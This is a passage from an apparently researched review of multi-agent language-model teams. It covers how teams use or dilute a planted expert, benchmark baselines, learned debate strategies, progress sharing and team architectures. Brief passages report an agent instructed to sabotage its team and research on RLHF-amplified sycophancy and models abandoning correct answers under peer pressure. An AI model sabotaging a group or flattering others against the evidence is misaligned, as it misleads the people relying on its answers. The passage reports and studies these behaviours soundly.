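Each team had four agents and no assigned roles. The agents first answered alone, then shared their answers and discussed the problem for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each agent then gave a final answer, and a majority vote decided the team's answer.

Two of the exercises are survival rankings. In the NASA moon survival task, a spaceship has crashed 200 miles from its mother ship, and the crew must rank 15 salvaged items by usefulness. Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, point out that a good ranking takes reasoning as well as facts. Matches, for example, are useless because nothing burns without oxygen. The error score, measured against a ranking by NASA experts, ranges from 0 to 112. Lost at Sea is a similar exercise about a yacht fire, scored against a ranking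 by the US Coast Guard. The third, Student Body President, is a hidden profile in which the team ranks four candidates.

Pappu and colleagues made one agent in each team the expert by giving it the official reasoning about every item or, in the election, all the hidden facts. In one condition, the team didn't know who the expert was. In another, the researchers named the expert in a message and told everyone to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for clear reasons, and avoid averaging. The expert also did each exercise alone. Each team had four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four copies of GPT-4o mini, or two of each. The table gives average errors, so lower is better.

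| Exercise | Team, expert hidden | Team, expert named | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

Pappu and colleagues divide a team's shortfall into two parts:

identification gap = error with the expert hidden − error with the expert named

leveraging gap = error with the expert named − error of the expert alone

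In Lost at Sea, naming the expert lowered the team's error by only 1.2 points and left it 10.6 points worse than the expert. In the moon exercise, naming the expert didn't help at all, and the team was again 10.6 points worse. So the teams' main difficulty in both exercises was using the expert's knowledge. Identifying the expert mattered more in the election task, where naming the expert removed between 31% and 43% of the shortfall, depending on whether the calculation uses the paper's average gaps or the differences between its average errors.

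Discussion might also lower accuracy by introducing mistakes. To check this, Pappu and colleagues gave all four agents the expert's information. These teams had errors of 16.2, 19.1 and 1.8 on the three exercises, about the same as a single expert, so discussion among experts was harmless. But four agents with the same information have little to disagree about, so the control doesn't show how well discussion settles disagreements.

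The wording of the message that named the expert mattered a good deal. Pappu and colleagues improved it with GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score better. In the moon exercise, the new wording cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two thirds of the gap to the expert's 13.6. The new message told agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in deliberation itself, since the best prompt almost eliminated deliberation. A developer who already knew which agent was the expert could skip the discussion and use that agent's answer.

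### Compromise in the transcripts

To find out how teams lost the expert's advantage, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the transcripts of teams that knew who the expert was. Where agents disagreed over the expert's ranking, the model recorded whether non-experts deferred or proposed a compromise in their turns, and whether experts persisted or gave way. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

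In one transcript from the Moon task, the expert refused to move a portable heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits already regulated temperature. Another agent called these points valid, but then proposed ranking the unit eighth as a compromise.

The table shows the correlation between each behaviour and the gap between the team and its expert. A positive correlation means that teams with more of the behaviour did worse relative to their expert.

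| Behaviour | Moon survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts defer | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-experts compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert persists | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

In the moon and election exercises, teams did better when non-experts deferred to the expert and worse when they compromised or the expert gave way. None of the correlations for Lost at Sea was clearly different from zero.

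With about 30 conversations per exercise, these correlations can't establish that compromise caused the errors. A team whose members start far from the expert's ranking has more to compromise over and may also end up with a worse result. The conversations also came from three different mixes of models, so a model that compromises more and ranks items worse would produce the same pattern. Compromise is still a plausible cause, because moving a good ranking toward worse ones will usually make it less accurate.

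### Larger teams and a saboteur

Compromise should cause larger errors in a larger team if every member's view counts equally. Suppose an item belongs in 12th place, the expert puts it there, and everyone else puts it sixth. Two agents that average their placings put the item ninth, three places off. A team of four puts it at 7.5 and a team of eight at 6.75, because the expert's share of the average falls from a half to an eighth.

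Pappu and colleagues call this effect expertise dilution. They compared teams of two, four and eight, and the gap between team and expert grew with team size in all three exercises (correlations of 0.32 to 0.59), even when teams were told who the expert was. But every team had exactly one expert, so larger teams also had a larger share of non-experts. A team that grew with the same proportion of experts might not get worse.

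Seeking consensus may also protect a team from a bad member. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to harm the team's performance, while the other agents had no special information. Performance on the two survival exercises dropped only slightly. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the majority diluted the saboteur's influence just as it diluted the expert's. However, they made only three runs per condition and did not label these transcripts.

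A team that discounts outliers treats an expert who disagrees with the majority the same as a saboteur. If three agents place an item sixth and one places it 12th, the median is sixth whether the outlier is an expert or a saboteur. To do better, the team has to judge the outlier's reasons or past reliability. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 did well both at using private facts and at resisting a lying scout, which suggests that a model can combine the two abilities.

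### The benchmarks against two baselines

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on five benchmarks, with 100 questions from each and two runs. They planted no expert, so the members differed only in their existing abilities. In one condition, the team received a hint naming an expert for each question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Best member | Vote without discussion | Team, no hint | Team with hint | Any-member score |
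|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Without the hint, teams came within two points of their best member on four of the five benchmarks, and with 100 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance. They fell clearly short only on MATH-500, by 10.5 points. The paper reports much larger gaps because it compares teams with the any-member score.

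The claim that teams fail to match their best member is therefore well supported for the exercises with a planted expert and for MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks, the teams failed to meet a much harder standard, which was to pick out whichever member was right on each question.

The teams seem to have followed their stronger members to some extent. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% and its teammates between 12.5% and 15%. A vote on their separate answers scored 14%, but the team scored 28% after discussion. On MATH-500, GPT-4o mini was also well ahead of its teammates, yet discussion improved on the vote by only two points. That team consisted entirely of older, weaker models, which may have been worse at checking one another's solutions. Even the successful teams wrote at least 20 messages per question to score about as well as one agent answering once.

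The results with the hint need a different baseline, because Pappu and colleagues used the answer key to choose the expert for each question. If several members were right, the researchers named one at random. If none was right, they named the member with the highest overall accuracy. A team that always copied the named agent's first answer would have reached the any-member score. With the hint, teams beat their best member on four benchmarks and came within half a point on the fifth. This isn't evidence of strong synergy, because the hint gave them information that no member had.

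The hint results show that teams can use a named expert. The hint closed 80% of the gap to the any-member score on SimpleQA, 75% on MATH-500, 55% on GPQA Diamond and 41% on Humanity's Last Exam, but none on MMLU Pro. By the paper's division, identifying the right member was the larger problem on the first three benchmarks, and using that member's answer was the larger problem on the other two. The SimpleQA figure is probably too high, because GEPA's prompt stated that the expert's answer was known to be correct. On GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, GEPA kept the original message, which only described the agent as the relative expert on the topic.

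Teams may have used experts better here than in the survival exercises partly because the questions were multiple-choice. Agents who disagree about an item's rank can settle on a position halfway between their rankings, but they can't do the same with two multiple-choice options.

### Confidence and influence

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, measured whose views prevail in discussions of multiple-choice questions. Groups of five agents, running GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen models, talked for five rounds. Bause and colleagues modelled each agent's new belief as a weighted mix of its initial belief, its latest belief and its peers' beliefs. The group's final belief is then a weighted average of the initial beliefs, and each agent's weight in that average measures its influence.

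The weights changed from question to question, and one or a few agents usually had most of the influence. An agent's confidence, especially relative to the others', strongly predicted its influence. More competent agents also tended to have more influence, so the groups partly followed the right members.

Bause and colleagues derive a condition under which such a group beats its best member:

specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret

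Specialisation gain is how much the group would improve on its best member by following the most competent agent on each question. Diversity is the benefit of averaging different beliefs, as in Page's theorem. Routing regret is the extra error from giving weight to less competent agents.

Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions. On half of them, agent A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and agent B gives it 0.5, and on the other half they swap. The squared error, summed over both options, is 0.02 for the agent that knows more and 0.50 for the other, so each agent averages 0.26. Always following the agent that knows more would reduce the error to 0.02, a specialisation gain of 0.24. If the group weights both agents equally, its routing regret is also 0.24, but diversity reduces its error by 0.08. The group's error is therefore 0.18, lower than either member's average of 0.26.

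The group's error falls further, to 0.04, if it gives 90% of the weight to the agent that knows more. If it gives 90% to the other agent, its error rises to 0.42, which is higher than either agent's average error. Following the most confident member therefore helps only if confidence is a reliable sign of competence. An overconfident agent can do more harm in a group that defers to confidence than in one that weights everyone equally.

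### Comparison with human groups

Pappu and colleagues contrast their language-model teams with human groups, which they say match their expert's performance once members know who the expert is. They cite several studies, including *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (Bonner, Baumann and Dalal, 2002). Meslec and colleagues found something similar in survival exercises, where groups that set out to improve on their most capable member's ranking beat that member on average. The language-model teams were told to take almost the same approach, but their errors were still more than 50% larger than the expert's. Pappu and colleagues did not test human teams themselves, so differences between the experiments may explain some of the contrast.

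People are worse at finding an expert on their own. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on people, describes small groups' bias toward treating all members as equally able, perhaps to avoid conflict. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) reports that people often mistake confidence or talkativeness for expertise. An expert may be able to prove a point when the problem has a demonstrably right answer, but the same paper argues that such problems are rare in organisations.

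A large difference in ability can also prevent a human pair from benefiting from discussion. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an experiment in which pairs judged visual contrast and negotiated when they disagreed. Partners of similar ability were more accurate together than the better partner was alone, but pairs with one much weaker partner were not.

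Hamada and colleagues gave the moon exercise to 25 groups of four or five students without naming an expert. The groups did better than individuals but no better than simply pooling the members' separate rankings. Human groups therefore don't reliably find and follow their best member either. Their clearest advantage over the language-model teams is how they respond once they know who the expert is.

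### Whether training causes compromise

Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that this training can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with users. If people prefer answers that accept their premises, the model can learn to agree even when the premises are false. But agreeing with a user is different from bargaining with teammates, and Pappu and colleagues present no direct evidence that training causes the compromises. Testing their conjecture would require comparing trained models with their base versions, which have learned only to predict text, and they acknowledge that they did not do this.

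*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compares base and trained models on a related behaviour, giving in to other models' wrong arguments. Each model received arguments from three other models, all supporting the same wrong answer, on questions it had answered correctly with high confidence. Across four model families and three ways of presenting the arguments, the base version gave in at least as often as the trained one in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages, Qwen's base version gave in on 92.0% of questions and its trained version on 37.9%.

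The tendency to follow peers therefore exists before this training, which can even reduce it. This result weakens Pappu and colleagues' conjecture but does not settle it, because abandoning a right answer under unanimous pressure is different from seeking a compromise with a named expert. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by running the moon exercise with base and trained versions of one model and counting the compromises. They would need to check that the base version can hold a discussion, since a team could also fail because its members lack that ability.

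Such a test should also include newer models. The strongest evidence that teams ignore a named expert comes from the psychology exercises, for which Pappu and colleagues chose two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to save money. They used more capable models only in the benchmarks, so the experiments can't show whether those models would follow an expert's ranking more closely.

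## Reaching answers that no member found alone

A group can exceed its any-member score only by producing answers that none of its members gave alone. In work by Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, a team of agents solving mathematics problems exceeded this score after learning how to organise its own discussions. But the team works through each problem up to ten times, while the any-member score counts only one answer from each member.

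### Strategies learned from 15 problems

The team for mathematics and physics consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Its discussions followed written strategies. Each strategy divides the discussion into phases and specifies who takes part in each phase, what they should do, and whether the other members receive a summary. It can also give a member a lasting role.

The team learned its strategies from 15 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. Its first strategy was a simple debate followed by a majority vote. For each problem, o3-mini, the member with the best training results, read the transcripts and outcomes and proposed up to three changes to the strategy in each of six rounds. When the team solved the problem with a changed strategy, it tried that strategy on five others. Another copy of o3-mini rejected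 any strategy that contained answers or facts from a training problem. Pappu and colleagues then chose ten strategies that complemented one another and made no further changes to them.

One of the ten strategies has members check one another's calculations step by step. Another has DeepSeek look for mistakes whenever the team seems to agree. On a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies and writes up a solution after each. o3-mini then reads the ten solutions and selects one. Its instructions are to look for specific errors, not to solve the problem itself. If several solutions have no apparent error, it must pick the most common answer among them, so this last step is partly a vote.

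The table gives accuracy in percent. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and linearization is the control in which o3-mini plays every role.

| Test | Best member | Vote on ten answers from one model | Linearization | Team | Any-member score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 74.0 | 84.7 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 43.3 | 60.8 | 51.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 42.2 | 53.4 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 57.8 |
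| HMMT 2026 | 26.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Physics | 71.1 | 71.5 | 68.4 | 77.2 | 76.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 55.4 | 58.7 | 66.7 | 59.0 |

The team beat both its best member and its any-member score on all five tests. It tied with linearization on HMMT. Its lead over the any-member score was large only on the three AIME contests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the biggest lead, 13.4 points in 2026, is about four problems.

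### A problem that all three members got wrong

One HMMT problem starts with a list of the numbers from 1 to 2,100. Each step replaces two numbers in the list with their greatest common divisor and least common multiple, until no replacement changes anything. The task is to find how many divisors the 2,026th smallest number then has. All three members answered incorrectly when they worked alone.

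In the discussion, o3-mini contributed the main idea, which is that a replacement only moves prime factors from one number to another. For example, 12 and 18 become 6 and 36. Before and after, one number contains a single factor of 2 and the other contains two, and the same is true of the factor 3. The process therefore ends by sorting the exponents of each prime, and the 2,026th number gets the 2,026th smallest exponent of every prime. Among the starting numbers, 1,969 contain at most three factors of 2 and 2,035 contain at most four, so the exponent of 2 is 4. The same count for the other primes gives

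2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 × 23

To count the divisors, one adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies the results. o3-mini mistakenly counted five primes with exponent 1 instead of six, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁵, or 1,920. DeepSeek pointed out the sixth prime and corrected the result to 3,840. Claude recalculated the exponents and confirmed the corrected result.

The exchange resembles Lorge and Solomon's Model B, in which people solve a puzzle together because each can manage a different part. But o3-mini had already done the hard part, and it might not have made the same slip in another attempt. The tie with linearization on this contest also suggests that o3-mini can correct some of its own errors when the strategies include checking its work.

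### Whether more attempts would have been enough

The team's ten strategies contain 68 turns of discussion, plus the members' initial solutions, the ten final write-ups and the judging. If each member has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is 27% with three attempts and 96% with 30.

The controls show that a method can exceed the any-member score without any exchange between different models. On AIME 2024, a vote on ten separate answers from o3-mini scored 75.8%, slightly above the any-member score of 73.3%. Linearization exceeded the any-member score on three of the five tests.

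Pappu and colleagues don't report pass@*n* at the team's full budget, or the token counts needed to work out *n*. They claim that the team found solutions unavailable to its members, but they have therefore shown this only for the members' single attempts.

The team beat linearization, the best available control, by an average of 8 points, but this lead could come from interaction or from using different models. Researchers could separate these effects by drawing many independent answers from all three models, at the same total cost, and having the same judge choose among them.

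It is also unclear how much the team gained from learning its strategies. The simple debate it started from averaged 54.1%, but Pappu and colleagues ran it only once per problem. A fair comparison would require running that debate ten times per problem and adding the judge.

### Producing a right answer and recognising it

Pappu and colleagues trained a second team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, on 25 graduate-level science questions and tested it on knowledge and logic. At least one of the team's write-ups had the right answer on 87.9% of questions, but the team selected a right answer on only 72.8%. This loss of 15 points in selection left the team below its any-member score of 79.6%. The mathematics team lost 8.5 points in the same way, falling from 75.2% to 66.7%.

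The 87.9% probably overstates how much the second team had worked out, because many of its questions were multiple-choice and one of the ten write-ups could have picked the right option by luck. Even so, a group that produces good answers needs some way to recognise them.

Psychologists say a task has high demonstrability if people can reliably tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning once someone has proposed it. Pappu and colleagues take the term from a 1986 study of mathematical problems by Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis. One AIME problem concerned sequences that start at 4, change by a fixed step and contain the number 24. Two of the three members allowed negative steps and answered 32, while Claude answered 178. A majority vote would have returned 32, but both of the others changed their answers after Claude showed that a sequence falling from 4 could reach 24 only at a negative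 position, which doesn't exist.

To measure demonstrability, Pappu and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect write-up of the same problem and asked ten other models which was better supported. The score is the share of comparisons in which the models chose the correct one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Test | Demonstrability | Team's gain over its best member, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.687 | 29.0 |
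| AIME 2025 | 0.559 | 20.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.550 | 20.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.537 | 10.7 |
| Graduate science | 0.534 | 7.3 |
| HMMT 2026 | 0.519 | 13.1 |
| Academic subjects | 0.517 | 2.7 |
| Physics | 0.423 | 6.1 |

A rank correlation compares the order of the tests in the two columns. If *d* is the difference between a test's two ranks and *N* is the number of tests, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*N* × (*N*² − 1))

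The squared differences add up to 8, so the result is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. It stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one test is left out.

This strong correlation doesn't establish that demonstrability causes the gains. Three of the eight tests are editions of the same contest, and the mathematics team learned its strategies from that contest. The team's gain also depends on a judge choosing right write-ups over wrong ones, which is almost exactly what the demonstrability score measures. The team also had much more room to improve on some tests than on others, since the best member scored 42.2% on AIME 2026 and 79.7% on academic subjects. The best member's error rate has a rank correlation of 0.76 with the team's gain, so room for improvement is a plausible rival explanation.

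The scores are low. Seven of the eight lie between 0.42 and 0.56, and on physics the judges preferred the wrong write-up more often than the right one. Most of the judges were small or old models, so a stronger panel might rank the tests differently. A direct experiment would keep the problems and the team the same and vary only how easy the solutions are to check. Pappu and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

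### Five communicating agents against 33 independent ones

Some tasks have a built-in signal of progress, such as a game's message that a player has completed a level. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents on such tasks in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. The agents were copies of one model, with no assigned roles or manager. They shared files and a log of what they had tried and how well it had worked. The researchers told each agent to take a different approach and to adopt another agent's only if its results were clearly better.

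Park and colleagues compare two quantities. Team@*k* is the success rate of a team of *k* communicating agents, and best@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* independent agents succeeds. If *s* of *n* solo attempts succeeded, then

best@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*. This is the same calculation as pass@*n*, but with the number of agents held equal instead of the number of tokens.

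The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games that come without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and clears a game by completing all its levels. Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games, with 64 solo attempts per game and 20 attempts for each team size. A team succeeded if any of its members cleared the game.

Teams of three cleared 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five cleared 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. It took 13 independent agents to match the teams of three and 33 to match the teams of five.

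All the successes of the five-agent teams came from four games.

| Game | Solo successes in 64 attempts | best@5 | team@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9% | 100% |
| AR25 | 1 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 | 7.8% | 15% |

LP85 is the strongest evidence that a group can do what its members can't do alone, since all 64 solo attempts failed and 13 of 20 teams succeeded. The estimate that it would take 33 independent agents to match a team of five is much less certain, because it depends on one solo success in each of two games, AR25 and SB26. If each game had had two solo successes, the estimate would be about 21.

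Teams could still get further than independent agents on the 21 games that no team of five cleared. Communication raised the average furthest level reached on 18 of the 25 games and lowered it on seven, by at most 0.85 of a level. The largest gain was 4.3 levels, on LP85.

Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate below 1% when it played these games alone. Park and colleagues chose it partly because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra complete the games easily, so communication could improve their performance very little. The findings therefore apply to tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

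### The cost in tokens and the loss at small budgets

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that methods matched only on the number of samples can still differ in tokens, time and cost. Teams of five generated about 24 million output tokens, almost twice as many as five independent agents. The teams' advantage is smaller when measured in tokens rather than agents, but it remains. Matching the teams of five took 6.6 times as many independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. For teams of three, the figures were 4.3 and 3.8.

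Communicating teams had a lower success rate than independent agents until each agent had generated about 400,000 output tokens, apparently because the teams spent their early effort on coordination. Park and colleagues also ran LP85 and SB26 with each team member limited to a fifth of the usual number of game actions, so that a team of five had the same total as a single agent. These teams did worse than the single agent in both games.

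The reverse experiment gave one agent five times the usual number of actions. It never cleared SB26 and did no better than 10% on LP85, compared with the team's 65%. A single agent with more actions therefore did not match a team on these two games. But Park and colleagues had selected them because communication helped there, so the result may not hold for the other games.

### Verified progress sharing

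Park and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call verified progress sharing. When one agent makes a discovery and the task confirms it, the others can continue from that point. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A needs one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B needs five for the first and one for the second. Either would take six hours alone. If they share their progress, A finishes the first stage in one hour and B then finishes the second in another, so the task takes two hours.

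In general, let *X*(*i*, *j*) be the time agent *i* needs for stage *j*. Then

best independent time = min over *i* of [ sum over *j* of *X*(*i*, *j*) ]

team time = sum over *j* of [ min over *i* of *X*(*i*, *j*) ]

The two formulas differ only in the order of operations, like those for the best member's score and the any-member score.

The advantage can be very large when a task has many stages. Suppose there are ten stages, each takes an agent one hour on average, and a discovery is equally likely at any moment. With a limit of five hours, a single agent finishes 3% of the time, and at least one of five independent agents finishes 15% of the time. A team of five that shares every discovery finishes more than 99.9% of the time. If its members copy one another so closely that they amount to two independent searchers, the figure drops to 54%.

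The model assumes that sharing a discovery takes no time or effort and that agents always know whether it is real progress. One run on a packing problem came close to these conditions. Three Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote programs to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and a scorer reported how much of the rectangle the pieces filled. After scores stalled near 0.80, one agent sent a message proposing to place each piece where it touches as many occupied squares as possible, but its own program was too slow to benefit. Another agent rebuilt the method from the message alone, made it faster and scored above 0.90. The third also counted contact with the walls, and further refinements raised the score to 0.945.

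Park and colleagues compared 20 teams of three with 60 solo runs, so both sides had 60 agents and three hours each. The best solo run reached 0.883, and the best earlier result was 0.894. Comparing the best run on each side suits a search for one good program but doesn't show how an average team performs.

A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents also worked for 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits. The team reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. This result comes from a single team.

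### A test where communication did not help

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, agents that communicated did no better than agents that worked separately. One Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded 52.5% of the time, and a team of two succeeded 60.7% of the time. When two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded 62.4% of the time, which differs from the team's result by less than two tasks.

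Park and colleagues suggest that the agents could not reliably recognise partial progress, because the official tests ran only after the agents had finished. In the model, such a task has a single stage, so the two formulas give the same time. This explanation would also fit the poor record of ordinary debate, in which agents can judge their progress only by one another's arguments.

The scoring may also have contributed. In ARC-AGI-3, each team member played its own copy of the game, and the team succeeded if any member did. In Terminal-Bench, the two team members worked on one shared result, while the two independent agents each produced a result and received credit for the better one. Park and colleagues did not vary the feedback within a single task. Hiding the scores from some of the packing teams would test their explanation more directly.

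### Teams of ten on twelve tasks

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 12 long tasks with automatic scoring, including formal proofs, structural design and fast programs for graphics chips. The agents ran Qwen3.8 27B, usually for 12 hours, and those in a team shared a forum. A team of ten scored higher on average than the best of ten independent agents on eight of the 12 tasks. Teams of two to nine scored higher in 48 of 65 combinations of task and team size.

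On one chip-programming task, the average team of ten agents beat the best of 100 independent agents, 13.1 to 11.8, with every agent working for the same time. On another, almost every attempt failed, so the agents had little to share, and the team scored lower than the best of ten independent agents.

The advantage of sharing depended on team size and model strength. On one machine-learning task, teams of two averaged 57.4 after six hours and the better of two independent agents averaged 57.6, so sharing made no difference. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried larger teams, scores fell as teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, groups of ten were clearly ahead on only some of eight tasks, because single agents already did very well on the easier ones.

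These comparisons matched the number of agents and their working time, but not their token use. They still support the main finding of Park and colleagues that agents can gain from sharing intermediate results when a scorer identifies which results are good. They used a different model and a wider range of tasks than Park and colleagues did.

### Searching for software flaws

A group can also find more than independent agents because it looks in more places. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The group found about three times as many flaws per token.

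Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to the core code, but roughly half of the flaws the group found lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so the group's freedom to choose where to search may explain much of the difference. A control with independent agents that could search anywhere would show how much the forum contributed.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the two methods together found more than either did alone. The counts don't show whether any flaw required several agents to find it. Anthropic reports that agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw. This may have helped, but Anthropic did not measure the effect separately.

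### Creative ideas

Creative work has no automatic scorer and often no single right answer. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with groups of people on six problems, such as reducing plastic waste and keeping employees from leaving. Five people rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and the creativity score was the product of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

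Groups of agents averaged 0.297, compared with 0.151 for human groups. Single agents already averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, so most of this difference does not depend on working in a group. The table compares each model working alone with its best-performing type of group.

| Model | One agent | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 0.289 | 0.345 |
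| o3, high reasoning effort | 0.306 | 0.345 |

Hu and colleagues picked the best group after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in the groups' favour. The groups' advantage is least certain for o3 with high reasoning effort, where the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

Discussion had a large effect on GPT-4.1. Its groups scored 0.212 when members proposed and rated ideas without discussing them, and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with earlier ones. For o3 with high reasoning effort, scores stayed between 0.322 and 0.345 with or without discussion. A model that reasons at length may already get on its own some of the benefit that GPT-4.1 gets from discussion.

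The effect of the discussion format remained after Hu and colleagues adjusted for the number of tokens each group used. That adjustment compares groups with other groups, so it doesn't show how well a single agent could do with as many tokens as a group, for instance by writing many ideas and submitting the one it rates highest. Larger groups did no better. With GPT-4.1, groups of three averaged 0.280 and groups of six averaged 0.271, a difference small enough to be chance.

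## Roles, managers and communication networks

Two groups with the same members, tools and computation can organise their work differently. In one, a manager might hand out tasks and check the results, while in the other every agent picks its own task and reads everyone's messages. Developers have tried many such arrangements, and some change little except the agents' job titles.

### Four kinds of structure

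Suppose a developer has four copies of one model build an online shop, and tells one copy that it is a security expert and another that it is a designer. If all four agents still have the same task, tools and messages to read, these roles exist in name only. Ferreira and colleagues gave their debaters personas of this kind, which lowered accuracy.

A division of labour gives agents different tasks, such as writing the database or the payment page. A manager assigns these tasks during the work and checks the results. A communication network determines whose messages each agent reads, and a developer can change it without changing anyone's task. Zhou and colleagues did this by placing different models at the centre of a star network, and found that groups did better when their more capable members had more links.

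Most working systems combine several of these features. A group with a manager usually also has a division of labour and a star-shaped communication network, so comparing it with a single agent can't show which of the three caused any difference in performance.

Fan and colleagues propose a ratio for such tests, which is the group's score divided by the best score a single agent can reach with the same resources. They accept that a design feature really contributes only if the ratio stays reliably above 1 for the group that has it. Suppose one agent scores 60, a group without a manager 30, and the same group with a manager 45. The manager raises the group's score by half, but the ratio is only 0.75, so a user would still do better with one agent.

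### Five architectures on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared one agent with four kinds of group. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, after an earlier version under the title *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The four kinds of group were:

- independent: the agents exchange nothing, and the software joins their outputs end to end
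- centralised: a manager assigns subtasks, and the other agents report only to it
- decentralised: all agents read one another and debate until they agree
- hybrid: a manager directs the work, but the other agents can also exchange some messages directly

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran all nine on four benchmarks and eight of them on two more, since Anthropic had withdrawn one model by then. They tested each pairing of model and benchmark with five architectures, for a total of 260 configurations, and kept the instructions and tools the same throughout.

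The table gives one agent's average score and the relative change from that score for two kinds of group. A change of +80.8% on Finance Agent means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The last column divides the centralised group's score by the independent group's.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Centralised ÷ independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | 1.15 |
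| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | 1.54 |
| Terminal-Bench (typed commands) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | 1.14 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | 1.66 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | 1.11 |

Decentralised groups gained 9.2% on web research and 5.6% on office tasks, slightly more than centralised groups, and 74.5% on financial analysis, slightly less than centralised groups. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of group was −0.3%.

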